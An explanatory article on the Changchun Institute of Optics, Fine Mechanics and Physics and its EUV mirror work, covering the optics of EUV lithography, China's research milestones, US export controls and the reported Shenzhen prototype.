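# The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics and Chinese EUV lithography

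## The institute and the optics that EUV lithography needs

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP) is a state research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun, in north-east China. It works on satellite cameras, large telescopes, tracking instruments, diffraction gratings and luminescent materials. It has also led Chinese work on the mirrors for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest layers of advanced chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and export bans keep them out of China (Li, Nan and colleagues, 2023, *Research and Progress on Optical Design of Exposure Systems in Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). China therefore needs to make its own mirrors to build an EUV machine.

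### A state optics institute

The physicist Wang Daheng founded the institute. He had studied applied optics in London, then given up a doctorate to spend six years at the British glassmaker Chance Brothers, where he learned to make optical glass. According to Wang Zhaoyu (2024) in *China Science Daily*, scientists and labourers in Changchun cleared rubbish and filled pits around an old factory with a furnace and a chimney in 1952. The first construction budget was 14 million jin of millet, about 7,000 tonnes. CIOMP's own *Introduction* (2014) gives 1952 as the founding year, but the Academy formally opened it, as its Institute of Instrumentation, on 23 January 1953. The institute changed its name in 1957 and absorbed a mechanics institute in 1960. It took its present name in 1999, when the Academy merged it with the Changchun Institute of Physics.

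The institute's early reputation rested on eight precision instruments, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Eight Large Items* (2024) treats as the beginning of China's optical instrument industry. One was an electron microscope, which Wang Daheng had proposed building in 1956. Soviet advisers rejected the idea because they estimated that China would need twelve years. In 1958 a team at the institute built one in 72 days by copying an imported Japanese microscope.

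Missile work followed in 1960, when the government asked the institute for a large cine-theodolite, a tracking camera that films a missile in flight while recording the exact angles at which the camera points. Yin (2023), in *王大珩*, a profile of Wang, describes the argument that this order, code-named Project 150, set off inside the institute. Some colleagues wanted to solve the hard technical problems and have a factory build the instrument. Wang wanted the institute to do everything from the first study to the finished product, because he thought the fine details would not survive the handover and a factory would have to duplicate the institute's test equipment anyway. Wang won, and the camera later supplied measurements for China's medium-range missile tests. Both this account and the newspaper's are celebratory and don't dwell on failures, but they agree on the working method, which the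 institute's staff still call "one pole to the bottom".

CIOMP still has defence ties. *Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics*, a profile in the directory of Academy institutes compiled by the American research organisation RAND, reports over 2,600 staff and rates CIOMP a "core defence partner", the highest of its categories. The rating is based on patents and co-authored papers from 2021 to 2025. CIOMP received 68 military-technology patents, which put it in the top percentile of the Academy institutes that RAND compared, and its researchers wrote 674 papers with at least one defence organisation. Co-authorship is a loose measure because RAND's list of defence organisations includes military hospitals and whole universities. Defence bodies funded only 42 of the institute's papers in those years, and RAND found no public sign of a recognised defence laboratory there.

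CIOMP also helped set up more than ten other institutions, including the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics (SIOM), which now works on EUV light sources. In its 2014 *Introduction*, CIOMP lists EUV projection lithography under "short-wave optics", along with a space telescope for observing the Sun in EUV light and an EUV camera for use on the Moon. All three need mirrors that reflect EUV light, which almost all materials absorb.

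### The path of the light

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of tin through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second, and a weak laser pulse flattens each one. A much stronger pulse then turns the flattened tin into a plasma at about 500,000 K. This pulse strips up to 13 electrons from a tin atom, according to *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, and the plasma emits light across a broad spectrum that includes 13.5 nm. The machine repeats this process 50,000 times a second.

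The laser comes from the German company TRUMPF. *长春光机所与德国等欧洲国家合作情况概述*, an undated overview of CIOMP's European partnerships, apparently from about 2016, mentions a two-year research contract between the institute and TRUMPF, the company's first with a Chinese research institution. The overview does not specify the contract's subject, and TRUMPF makes many kinds of industrial laser, so the contract is not evidence of cooperation on EUV.

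A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector faces the plasma. Its surface follows an ellipsoid with the plasma at one focus, so it reflects the light it catches to the other focus, where the light passes into the rest of the machine. Tin debris also hits the collector. In their review *Research Progress on Surface Contamination and Cleaning Techniques of Extreme Ultraviolet Multilayer Coatings*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues at SIOM (2025) put the collector's lifetime at 34 hours at most if nothing holds the debris back. The main remedy is hydrogen gas, which slows the tin ions before they reach the mirror. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin that has already landed, forming a volatile compound that the gas stream carries away. Bits&Chips reports that ASML's collectors typically run for well over a year.

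The light next reaches the illumination mirrors, of which the standard EUV machine has four and the newest type has three. They even out the beam and direct it onto the mask, the plate that carries an enlarged version of the chip pattern. An EUV mask is itself a mirror, with an absorbing material on top that leaves the pattern's bright parts bare, whereas the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography shines light through a transparent mask. The reflected light enters the projection objective, which has six mirrors in the standard machine. It shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and images it on the wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The beam covers only a narrow strip at a time, so the mask and wafer move in step, the mask four times as fast, until the strip has swept the whole pattern.

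### Why every optic is a mirror

A photon at 13.5 nm carries about 92 electronvolts of energy, against 6.4 for the 193 nm light of the most advanced DUV machines. That is enough to knock electrons out of any material, so glass, water and air all absorb it. Air would stop the beam before it reached the wafer, so the whole path has to run through a vacuum chamber with only traces of gas. Lenses would also absorb the light, so mirrors have to do all the focusing.

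Ordinary mirrors do not work either, at least for light that arrives nearly head-on. A boundary between two materials reflects more light when their refractive indices differ more, and at 13.5 nm every material has an index close to 1. Molybdenum (about 0.92) and silicon (about 1.00) differ more than most usable pairs, but a single boundary between them reflects only (0.08 / 1.92)², or roughly 0.2%, of the light.

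A multilayer mirror gets round this by interference. It stacks dozens of molybdenum and silicon pairs, each pair about 7 nm thick. Light that reflects one pair deeper travels an extra distance of twice the pair's thickness, which comes to about one wavelength, and so it rejoins the light from the pair above with its crests lined up. Waves in step add their amplitudes, and brightness goes as the square of amplitude, so many feeble reflections build up into a strong one. For light that strikes at an angle θ from the perpendicular, the condition is approximately

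2 × d × cos θ = wavelength,

where d is the thickness of one pair. Absorption sets the limit, since hardly any light gets down to the deepest layers and back. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives over 100 layers for each of its mirrors, and Huang and colleagues work with a reflectivity of 67 to 68% for a clean molybdenum-silicon mirror. The remaining third of the light turns mostly into heat, which bends the mirror slightly.

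### Resolution, light and wavefront

All this trouble buys a short wavelength. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as

CD = k1 × wavelength / NA.

CD, the critical dimension, is the feature size. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the objective gathers, and a larger NA allows finer detail. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the mask design and the light-sensitive coating, and it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

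At k1 = 0.4, which a factory can achieve comfortably, the best DUV machines print about 57 nm (0.4 × 193 / 1.35). They reach an NA of 1.35 by putting a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33 but prints about 16 nm (0.4 × 13.5 / 0.33). Even at the limit of k1 = 0.25, the DUV machines stop at about 36 nm, and a chipmaker who wants anything finer from them has to expose the same layer several times with different masks. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* quotes a resolution of 13 nm for the 0.33 machines, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. ASML's newest type raises the NA to 0.55, which gives about 10 nm at k1 = 0.4.

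Between the collector and the wafer, the beam loses light at each of 11 reflections, off four illumination mirrors, the mask and six projection mirrors. If each reflects 70%, about 2.0% of the light reaches the wafer (0.70 to the 11th power). At 65%, about 0.9% does. A drop of five percentage points in reflectivity therefore cuts the light at the wafer by more than half, though it would hardly matter in a telescope with two mirrors. The same exposure then takes more than twice as long or needs a source more than twice as powerful. With Huang and colleagues' real-world figures of 67 to 68%, 1.2 to 1.4% of the light reaches the wafer.

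Small losses of reflectivity during use matter for the same reason. EUV light breaks up stray vapours from the wafer's coating, which leaves a carbon film on the mirrors. Huang and colleagues report that a film 1 to 3 nm thick lowers a mirror's reflectivity by at least 1%. If all 11 surfaces lose 1%, about a tenth of the light is lost.

Enough light on the wafer is no use if the image is blurred. A perfect objective sends light towards each image point as a smooth spherical wave. The wavefront error is how far the real wave departs from that ideal shape, in nanometres RMS (root mean square, a kind of average over the whole wave). A standard measure of image quality is the Strehl ratio, the peak brightness of a point's image divided by the peak that a perfect objective would give. For small errors it is approximately

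Strehl ratio = exp(−(2π × error / wavelength)²).

The Strehl ratio depends on the error as a fraction of the wavelength, so EUV optics tolerate much less error than DUV optics. An error of 1 nm leaves a 193 nm objective with a Strehl ratio of 99.9%, which is practically perfect. At 13.5 nm, the same error gives 81%, about the lowest ratio that optical engineers usually accept as good imaging. An error of 2 nm gives 42%, and 0.5 nm gives 95%.

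To keep the wavefront error of the whole six-mirror objective to 1 nm, each mirror's surface can depart from its design by only about 0.2 nm RMS, roughly the width of an atom. A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path both on the way in and on the way out, so a surface error of s adds an error of 2s to the wavefront. Unrelated errors on six mirrors add as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving a total of 2 × √6 × s, or about 4.9 times s. Any error from mounting, alignment or heat would make the limit for each surface tighter.

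### Shaping, measuring and coating the mirrors

An EUV objective has only six mirrors, because each additional one would lose another third of the light, so each mirror has to correct more of the image's errors than a lens in a DUV objective, which can use many lenses. The mirrors are therefore aspheres, surfaces whose curvature changes from the centre to the edge. Spheres are easier to make, because two surfaces rubbed together at random wear towards a spherical shape. To make an asphere, the optician has to remove material point by point, with a small polishing tool or a beam of ions that knocks atoms off the surface, without leaving ripples. Errors in the overall shape distort the image, ripples of around a millimetre scatter light into parts of the pattern that should stay dark, and finer roughness lowers the reflectivity, so the mirror has to be accurate at all these scales. One of the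 doctoral topics in CIOMP's 2014 prospectus is sub-nanometre shaping and testing over the full range of scales.

Opticians can correct only the errors they can measure. They compare the mirror with a reference wave in an interferometer, which turns height differences into a pattern of light and dark fringes. The reference has to be at least as accurate as the mirror. An aspheric mirror also needs auxiliary optics that bend the reference wave to match its shape, and any flaw in those optics looks like a flaw in the mirror. An optician who relies on a faulty test will polish the error into the surface. Measurement is therefore a plausible bottleneck for a newcomer, who has to build the measuring instruments as well as the mirrors.

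Coating is the last step, and it can spoil a good surface. The layers must have the right thickness across the whole mirror. If the layer pairs are 1% too thick, the wavelength of best reflection shifts by 1%, or 0.135 nm, and a multilayer reflects well only over a band about half a nanometre wide. Light strikes different parts of a curved mirror at different angles, so the coater must also vary the thickness from centre to edge to satisfy the interference condition, which depends on cos θ. Stress in the finished stack can bend the glass underneath. A protective cap, often of ruthenium, goes on top. According to Huang and colleagues, 2 to 3 nm of ruthenium makes a mirror last 30 to 40 times as long as one that ends in bare silicon.

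The finished mirrors must still be assembled in one frame. Cao, Li and Sun (2015), in *Compensator Selection and Accuracy Analysis for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithographic Objective*, repeatedly simulated the assembly of an NA 0.33 objective with random positioning errors. Their design stayed below 1 nm of wavefront error in 97.7% of cases, provided that the tightest spacings were accurate to 2 micrometres and the final spacing and centring adjustments to 0.1 micrometre. The simulation shows how precisely the objective would have to be assembled, but not whether anyone in China could make its mirrors.

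Chipmakers use ASML's EUV machines for the most intricate layers of their 7, 5 and 3 nm generations of chips, which include the processors that train and run large AI models. (The generation names are trade labels and no longer measure anything on the chip.) ASML has no commercial rival in EUV, and the German company Zeiss makes the optics for all of ASML's machines. This narrow supply gives governments much of their power to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on, an approach called compute governance.

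## From a first laboratory device to a 32 nm exposure, 1990s to 2017

CIOMP and the Harbin Institute of Technology started working on EUV light sources and imaging in the 1990s, according to *Global technical cooperation from the perspective of extreme ultraviolet lithography development* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The Japanese telephone company NTT had reported the first EUV exposures in 1986, and in 1997 Intel and other chipmakers set up a company with three US national laboratories to develop the technique. CIOMP first worked on plasma sources, very smooth polishing and multilayer coatings. In 2002 it presented China's first EUV lithography device, which combined them.

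### The 2002 device

*极紫外投影光刻原理装置的集成研究* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2002) describes how the device worked. An infrared laser fired ten pulses a second at a copper target, and the resulting plasma gave off light at 13 nm. Each pulse also threw out debris and left a pit in the copper, so the target rotated to keep fresh metal in the beam. A condenser mirror with a nickel-phosphorus coating collected the light and sent it to the mask. The light hit this mirror at only a few degrees to its surface, an angle at which even a plain metal coating reflects EUV light fairly well. The mask let the light through, unlike the reflective masks of production machines.

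The projection objective was a Schwarzschild design, in which a small convex mirror faces a larger concave one. Both mirrors are spherical and share a centre of curvature. The objective shrank the mask pattern ten times, into a circle 0.1 mm across, with a design resolution better than 100 nm. With the right ratio of radii, the two mirrors cancel the simplest image errors, but more complicated errors remain and limit the NA and field size. Jin and colleagues knew that a useful machine would need aspheres, but they chose spheres because they could not yet make aspheres accurately enough.

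Focusing was difficult because the image stayed sharp over a depth of less than 1 µm. The researchers solved this by moving the mask instead of the wafer. In a system that shrinks the pattern ten times, moving the mask along the beam shifts the image a hundredth as far, so a stage with 1 µm steps could adjust the focus in steps of 0.01 µm.

The mirrors carried 81 layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflected 60% of the light. Ideally, the layer pairs would have been 6.70 nm thick on one mirror and 6.63 nm on the other, since the light struck the two at different angles. But the coating process was only accurate to 0.1 nm, so both mirrors got 6.70 nm pairs.

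The weak point was the shape of the mirrors. Jin and colleagues calculated that each surface had to be accurate to about 0.5 nm RMS, but theirs had errors of up to 5 nm. After aligning the objective, they measured a wavefront error of 0.028 of the 632.8 nm test wavelength, or about 18 nm. That is more than one wavelength of EUV light, far too much for the Strehl formula to apply, and about 19 times the limit they had set for near-perfect imaging. They traced it to ring-shaped errors left by the polishing. They believed the underlying cause was that their commercial interferometer, made by the American company Zygo, could not measure the surfaces accurately enough to guide the polishing. They were building a better instrument.

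Their paper reports no printed pattern. Li, Nan and colleagues, citing Jin's 2003 doctoral thesis, give the size of the device's printed features as 0.75 µm, more than seven times as coarse as the design resolution. The American laboratories had printed 100 nm features in 2001 with a four-mirror objective whose field measured 26 by 1.5 mm.

CIOMP later did better with a similar system. Li (2013), in *EUVL Activities in China*, lists a two-mirror objective at the institute, with an NA of 0.1 and a laser-plasma source, that printed 250 nm patterns, and cites a 2007 conference paper for the result. The system could be the 2002 device with better mirrors, because the number of mirrors, source type and funder (the National Natural Science Foundation of China) all match, but Li does not say so. The result was still far from what the NA allowed. The objective would print 54 nm at a k1 of 0.4, and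 250 nm corresponds to a k1 of about 1.9.

### The national project

More money came from Major Project 02, the national programme for chipmaking equipment and processes. China's science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020 had selected a few "major projects" on which the state would concentrate its effort, according to the Institute of Chemistry, Chinese Academy of Sciences' *化学所承担的国家科技重大专项(02专项)极紫外光刻胶项目顺利通过国家验收*. In 2008 the programme listed EUV lithography as forward-looking research for the 32 to 22 nm generations of chips. CIOMP led the project, "Research on key technologies of EUV lithography". Zeng and colleagues name six partners: three institutes that, like CIOMP, belong to the Academy (SIOM, the Institute of Optics and Electronics and the Institute of Microelectronics) and three universities (Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing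 Institute of Technology).

Their publications from those years suggest that Beijing designed objectives and illumination systems, the Institute of Microelectronics made masks, and SIOM, Harbin and Huazhong studied light sources. Some of the expertise came from Japan. Li Yanqiu, who gave the 2013 talk and led the design work in Beijing, had designed EUV optics at the Himeji Institute of Technology around 2000 with Hiroo Kinoshita, the engineer behind NTT's first exposures.

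The light sources lagged behind the optics, and Li's slides describe the work on them as "very basic research". Two years later, in a talk also titled *EUVL Activities in China*, Wang reported that SIOM had produced 13.5 nm light from tin droplets and was aiming for 10 watts. ASML had installed its first pre-production machines at customers' sites in 2011.

Under the same programme, the Institute of Chemistry ran a separate project with two partners on the resist, the light-sensitive coating for the wafer. The project's notice shows what the programme meant by "acceptance". In May 2018, one panel of experts checked the technical results and another checked the accounts. They heard reports from the researchers and from a team that had run tests on site, and compared the results with the targets in the project's contract. A project that passed had therefore met its contract targets, which in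 forward-looking research may be far from anything a factory can use.

### Coatings and measurements

By 2013 CIOMP's molybdenum-silicon coatings reflected 65% of the light, up from 60% on the first device. This raises the share of light that passes through a two-mirror objective from 36% to 42%. In a production machine, with 11 reflections, it would multiply the light reaching the wafer by 2.4. Jin and colleagues had already cited coatings from elsewhere that reflected more than 66%, so CIOMP was slightly behind the best published results.

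Measuring the mirrors was harder. Jin and colleagues wanted a point diffraction interferometer, which sends light through a pinhole so small that the light spreads out as an almost perfect spherical wave. This wave replaces the reference surface of an ordinary interferometer. Li reports that CIOMP had one with a repeatability of 0.31 nm RMS, but gives no figure for its accuracy. Repeatability is how closely successive measurements agree with one another, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Beijing's instrument had a repeatability of 0.55 nm but an absolute accuracy of only 5 nm.

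Wang quotes two testing errors for CIOMP, both from 2014 theses. The error for aspheres was 0.8 nm RMS, in a test whose auxiliary optic was a computer-generated hologram, a plate with a finely calculated pattern. An "absolute" method, which compares measurements of the same mirror in several rotated positions to separate the mirror's errors from the instrument's, had an error of only 0.1 nm. But rotation can't reveal errors that look the same in every position, such as the ring-shaped errors that spoiled the 2002 device.

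In the same talk, Wang lists a CIOMP objective with an NA of 0.25, a field of 0.5 by 0.3 mm and a wavefront error of 0.23 nm RMS, which would give a Strehl ratio of 98.9%. Wang does not specify whether anyone had measured this error, and it is probably a design value. If the objective had two mirrors, each surface would have to be accurate to about 0.08 nm, a tenth of the 0.8 nm testing error for aspheres. An error of 0.8 nm on each mirror would add about 2.3 nm to the wavefront (2 × √2 × 0.8).

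### The 32 nm lines

In November 2016 CIOMP announced that the EUV project had completed its on-site tests, and in June 2017 it announced that the project had passed acceptance. Li, Nan and colleagues report that the institute built a two-mirror objective with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm RMS, installed it in an exposure device and printed lines 32 nm wide in resist.

An error of 0.75 nm gives a Strehl ratio of 88.5%, well within the range for good imaging. If the two mirrors contributed equally and nothing else added to the error, their surfaces were accurate to about 0.27 nm RMS. The surface errors on the first device had been up to 5 nm. CIOMP had evidently solved much of the measurement problem, since it could not have polished the mirrors this accurately without a test of comparable accuracy.

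The evidence for the 0.75 nm figure is the institute's own announcement, which Li, Nan and colleagues cite rather than a paper with the measurements. The programme's experts checked the project's results, but they were not fully independent. Cao Jianlin, who headed the programme's lithography effort and spoke at the acceptance meeting, had co-written the 2002 paper. Still, an objective with errors like those of 2002 could not have printed 32 nm lines, so the lines support the claim of a large improvement, though they do not confirm the exact figure.

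The lines were China's first at 32 nm made by EUV projection lithography, in which an objective images a mask. CIOMP's supporters called them the first made by EUV lithography, which is too broad. By 2013 the Institute of Chemistry had already made lines of about 30 to 32 nm in EUV resist at the Shanghai synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright light. It used interference, in which overlapping beams form stripes without an objective. Interference works well for testing a resist, but it can only produce regular patterns, not the layout of a chip.

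Two-mirror objectives abroad had reached the same line width much earlier. In 2004 two American national laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore, built a small exposure tool with Zeiss. It had two aspheric mirrors, an NA of 0.3 and a wavefront error of 0.4 nm, and it printed 32 nm features in a field of 0.2 by 0.6 mm. The table compares this tool with CIOMP's devices and two ASML machines, using figures from Li, Nan and colleagues and Strehl ratios calculated from those figures.

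| Objective | Mirrors | Wavefront error | Strehl ratio | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIOMP, 2002 | 2 | about 18 nm | formula does not apply | 750 nm |
| US laboratories and Zeiss, 2004 | 2 | 0.4 nm | 97% | 32 nm |
| ASML NXE:3100, 2011 | 6 | below 0.8 nm | over 87% | 27 nm |
| CIOMP, tested 2016 | 2 | below 0.75 nm | over 88% | 32 nm |
| ASML NXE:3350B, 2016 | 6 | below 0.3 nm | over 98% | 16 nm |

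CIOMP was about 12 years behind the American tool in line width, and its stated limit on wavefront error, 0.75 nm, was nearly twice as large. Its lag behind ASML is harder to put in years, because the NXE:3100's wavefront figure looked similar but that machine had six mirrors and a far larger field.

### From two mirrors to six

The main optical difference is the size of the field. Two mirrors can form a very sharp image near the axis, but the image gets worse away from it, and two surfaces leave little room to correct this. The field of the 2004 tool covered 0.12 square millimetres. CIOMP's design for a six-mirror objective covers a curved strip of 26 by 2 mm, more than 400 times the area, and the image has to be sharp and undistorted across the whole strip. The mirrors in such an objective are also off-axis sections of aspheres, so that the beam can pass between them. In a two-mirror objective,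 one mirror blocks the middle of the beam.

A scanner also has to move the mask and wafer in step to within nanometres. CIOMP's exposure device printed one small patch with both at rest, so it did not need stages that could do this. It did not need a powerful source either. A research tool that exposes a few patches a day avoids the mirror heating that strong light causes in a production machine. In a 2007 simulation that Li, Nan and colleagues describe, the hottest mirror of a six-mirror objective warmed by 8.5 °C when the machine exposed 100 wafers an hour. The resulting distortion of the mirrors caused a wavefront error of 0.32 nm, more than the entire error of ASML's 2016 machine.

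Zeng and colleagues think these interacting effects make lithography different from space technology. A rocket team and a camera team can work almost independently on a satellite mission, because the rocket's lifting power hardly affects the camera's images. In a lithography machine, the width of a printed line depends on the source, the illumination, the mask, the objective, the stages and the resist all at once. If they are right, CIOMP's experience with satellite cameras helps with making mirrors but much less with getting a whole machine to work. They also think nobody can build such a machine alone. Of ASML's 120 papers at the field's main conference from 1997 to 2019, 100 had co-authors from other organisations, in 11 countries. The partners they name in CIOMP's project were all Chinese.

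CIOMP's designs were ahead of what it had built. Its six-mirror design of 2015, with an NA of 0.33, had a calculated wavefront error below 0.36 nm, and one from 2020 had an error below 0.19 nm. A 2021 design with an NA of 0.55 reached 0.42 nm. Li, Nan and colleagues judge these designs, and those from Beijing, comparable to the ones that foreign companies have published. They work at Beijing Institute of Technology, so they are partly assessing their own work, and they note that companies keep most of their design data secret. They add that foreign firms can design, make and test complete objectives, while Chinese research has concentrated on design, tolerances and heat. The calculated errors assume perfect mirrors, so they don't show how accurately CIOMP could make them.

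In 2017 China started a follow-up programme to develop objectives and illumination systems with NAs of 0.33 and 0.55, the values of ASML's standard and newest EUV machines. Its goal was to move directly from a two-mirror research tool to the optics of production scanners. That year China also began work on a DUV machine with an NA of 1.35, the highest that such machines achieve.

### DUV optics and Guoke Jingmi

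CIOMP also worked on lenses and coatings for DUV lithography, which was closer to a product than EUV was. In *深紫外光刻光学薄膜* (2015), Zhang, Cai and Shi of CIOMP discuss how to coat large curved DUV optics evenly and keep them from degrading under the laser. A national major-project grant paid for that work. By 2020 the national programme had produced a prototype DUV machine for the 90 nm generation, with an NA of 0.75.

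The institute spun off a company, Guoke Jingmi (国科精密), to make lithography optics. Few public documents describe its ownership, its products or its deliveries to Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main maker of lithography machines. The China Project's *China’s semiconductor industry can’t quit German optics* (2023) does not list Guoke Jingmi among SMEE's suppliers. One of the three Chinese optics firms the article names, UP Optotech in Changchun, also has ties to CIOMP, which backed its founding in 2001.

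UP Optotech's accounts show that it still depended on foreign parts. Its largest supplier in 2021 was the German chip designer iC-Haus, with 11.5% of its purchases, and in 2018 it was the American company Newport. UP Optotech wrote in its 2022 report that it needed to replace imports. The purchases from iC-Haus are weak evidence about mirrors or lenses, since iC-Haus sells specialised chips and UP Optotech makes other things besides parts for SMEE. But they show why calling a lithography machine "Chinese-made" can be misleading. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The China Project that Japan in the 1980s claimed its satellites were fully domestic by counting only its direct suppliers, many of which bought crucial components abroad.

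## Export controls, the US listing and the Shenzhen prototype, 2018 to 2025

Foreign lithography equipment became harder for China to buy after 2018, when the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling it EUV machines. The Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML needs to export them. ASML told the Reuters journalist Fanny Potkin (2025), for *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

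### Controls on products and controls on buyers

Export controls can target either a product or a buyer. The ban on EUV machines is a product control and applies to every customer in China. A buyer control names an organisation and can cover almost anything it orders, including goods that others can import freely. The main American buyer control is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

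The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the US product controls on chips, dates the main rounds to 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. The 2022 rules restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Potkin, the controls also targeted DUV machines, to keep China at least a generation behind in chipmaking. In September 2023 the Dutch government began requiring ASML to get a licence to export the more advanced of its immersion DUV machines, the type with water under the last lens. A year later it extended the requirement to two older immersion models. Unlike a ban, the requirement lets the government approve individual sales.

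US law also covers some goods made abroad with American technology. The December 2024 rules extended this reach to more chipmaking equipment. Yicai Global's *The United States has added more than 130 Chinese companies*, citing Reuters, lists Malaysia, Singapore, Israel, Taiwan and South Korea as the places affected, but not the Netherlands or Japan. Those two countries are home to ASML, Nikon and Canon, the main foreign makers of lithography machines. Sales of their machines therefore still depended largely on Dutch and Japanese licensing.

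On the same day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 organisations, 136 of them in China, to its list of restricted buyers and revised the existing entry for SMEE, the lithography machine maker (*Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2024). The additions included the Institute of Microelectronics, which had been CIOMP's partner in the national EUV project. The bureau also added the equipment maker SiCarrier and the lithography company Yuliangsheng because it saw a significant risk that they would help Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, to get advanced chips made in China. It listed seven more companies for developing lithography technology together with factories that make advanced chips for military use.

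### CIOMP on the Entity List

Five weeks later, on 6 January 2025, the bureau added 13 organisations to the Entity List, including CIOMP and SIOM (*Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). Exporters now need a licence to send either institute any item subject to US export rules. The bureau reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so it will normally refuse them.

The licence requirement covers ordinary laboratory equipment as well as advanced technology. Zygo, for example, would now need a licence to ship CIOMP another interferometer from the United States, or even a spare part for the one CIOMP used to test its first EUV mirrors.

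CIOMP's entry is narrower than that of the Institute of Microelectronics because it lacks Footnote 5, which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made equipment produced with American technology. A German or Japanese company can therefore supply CIOMP without a US licence unless its product falls under US rules for another reason, such as its American content. The company's own government may still object.

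The listing also came too late to affect construction of the Shenzhen prototype, which Potkin's sources say was complete in early 2025. Until January 2025, CIOMP could buy any American instrument that the product controls did not cover. Removing CIOMP from the list will be harder than adding it was, because the committee of US government departments that manages the list adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

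The bureau gave the same grounds for listing seven organisations: CIOMP, SIOM, Ji Hua Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory, two optics companies and an electronics company. It wrote that they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. It also cited "demonstrable ties to activities of concern", including hypersonic weapons and software for modelling weapons damage. The bureau did not specify which of the seven did what, so the notice is not evidence that CIOMP worked on hypersonic weapons.

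RAND's profile of CIOMP gives some independent support for the general military grounds. RAND counts at least 14 defence awards, most of them undated. One of the institute's laboratories says on its website that it has completed reconnaissance projects for the science and technology commission of China's top military body. The same laboratory's image-processing department reports "military-civil fusion" work with Huawei and Ji Hua Laboratory. These ties concern imaging, and the profile doesn't mention hypersonic weapons.

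The notice does not mention lithography either. The bureau had cited lithography for the seven companies in December, so the omission is weak evidence against EUV as the reason. EUV may still have played a part, since the bureau listed the Academy's leading institute for EUV mirrors and a leading one for EUV light sources on the same day, and it may not have published all its reasons. Whatever the motive, the licence requirement applies to all of CIOMP, including its lithography laboratories.

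### CIOMP's companies and the rule on subsidiaries

An Entity List entry does not automatically cover companies that the listed organisation owns. The December 2024 and January 2025 additions include neither UP Optotech nor Guoke Jingmi, CIOMP's lithography-optics spin-off. CIOMP is UP Optotech's controlling shareholder, according to a UP Optotech board notice of August 2022. Either company could still be listed, because the bureau has added Chinese companies in many other rules.

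In the December rule, the bureau listed Changguang Jizhi Optical Technology, also called Zetop, in the same group as SiCarrier, for the risk of helping Huawei. Zetop's name and Changchun address suggest it might belong to CIOMP, which has a stake in several companies whose names begin with "Changguang", but the bureau did not mention a link to the institute.

In September 2025 the bureau tried to close the gap for subsidiaries with its Affiliates Rule, which it later suspended. The rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations, and it added together the stakes of several listed owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

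The rule would certainly have covered CIOMP's wholly owned holding company, Changchun Changguang Precision Instrument Group. It is less clear whether it would have covered UP Optotech, because a shareholder can control a listed company with less than half of its shares. If UP Optotech was covered, the restrictions would also have applied to companies in which it held at least half. These could have included Changguang Yuhang, a composites company in which UP Optotech was planning in 2022 to raise its stake from 11.11% to 51.11%. Too little is known about Guoke Jingmi's ownership to tell whether the rule would have covered it.

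The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. Its suspension was one of several concessions in the October 2025 trade negotiations between the United States and China, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The bureau suspended the rule on 10 November with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which applied to all countries, not only China. A year later it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In response, China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own measures against certain American companies by two months on 9 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

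During the suspension, the restrictions apply only to the organisations and addresses on the list, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, a note by the law firm Fenwick. An American supplier can therefore sell uncontrolled goods to an unlisted company that CIOMP owns. The supplier still needs a licence if CIOMP itself is a party to the sale, for instance as the final user.

### The machine in Shenzhen

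On 17 December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The report's main sources, two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, said former ASML engineers had built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's, finished it in early 2025 and were still testing it. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team made it many times larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus, after failing to match their size. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips.

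Many of the engineers were Chinese-born and had recently retired from ASML. Two people separately confirmed that recruits received identity cards under false names. Recruits had to use those names even with former colleagues they recognised. Another team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles parts of EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus.

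The parts came from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets. Intermediary companies sometimes hid the real buyer. Two people also told Potkin that the prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

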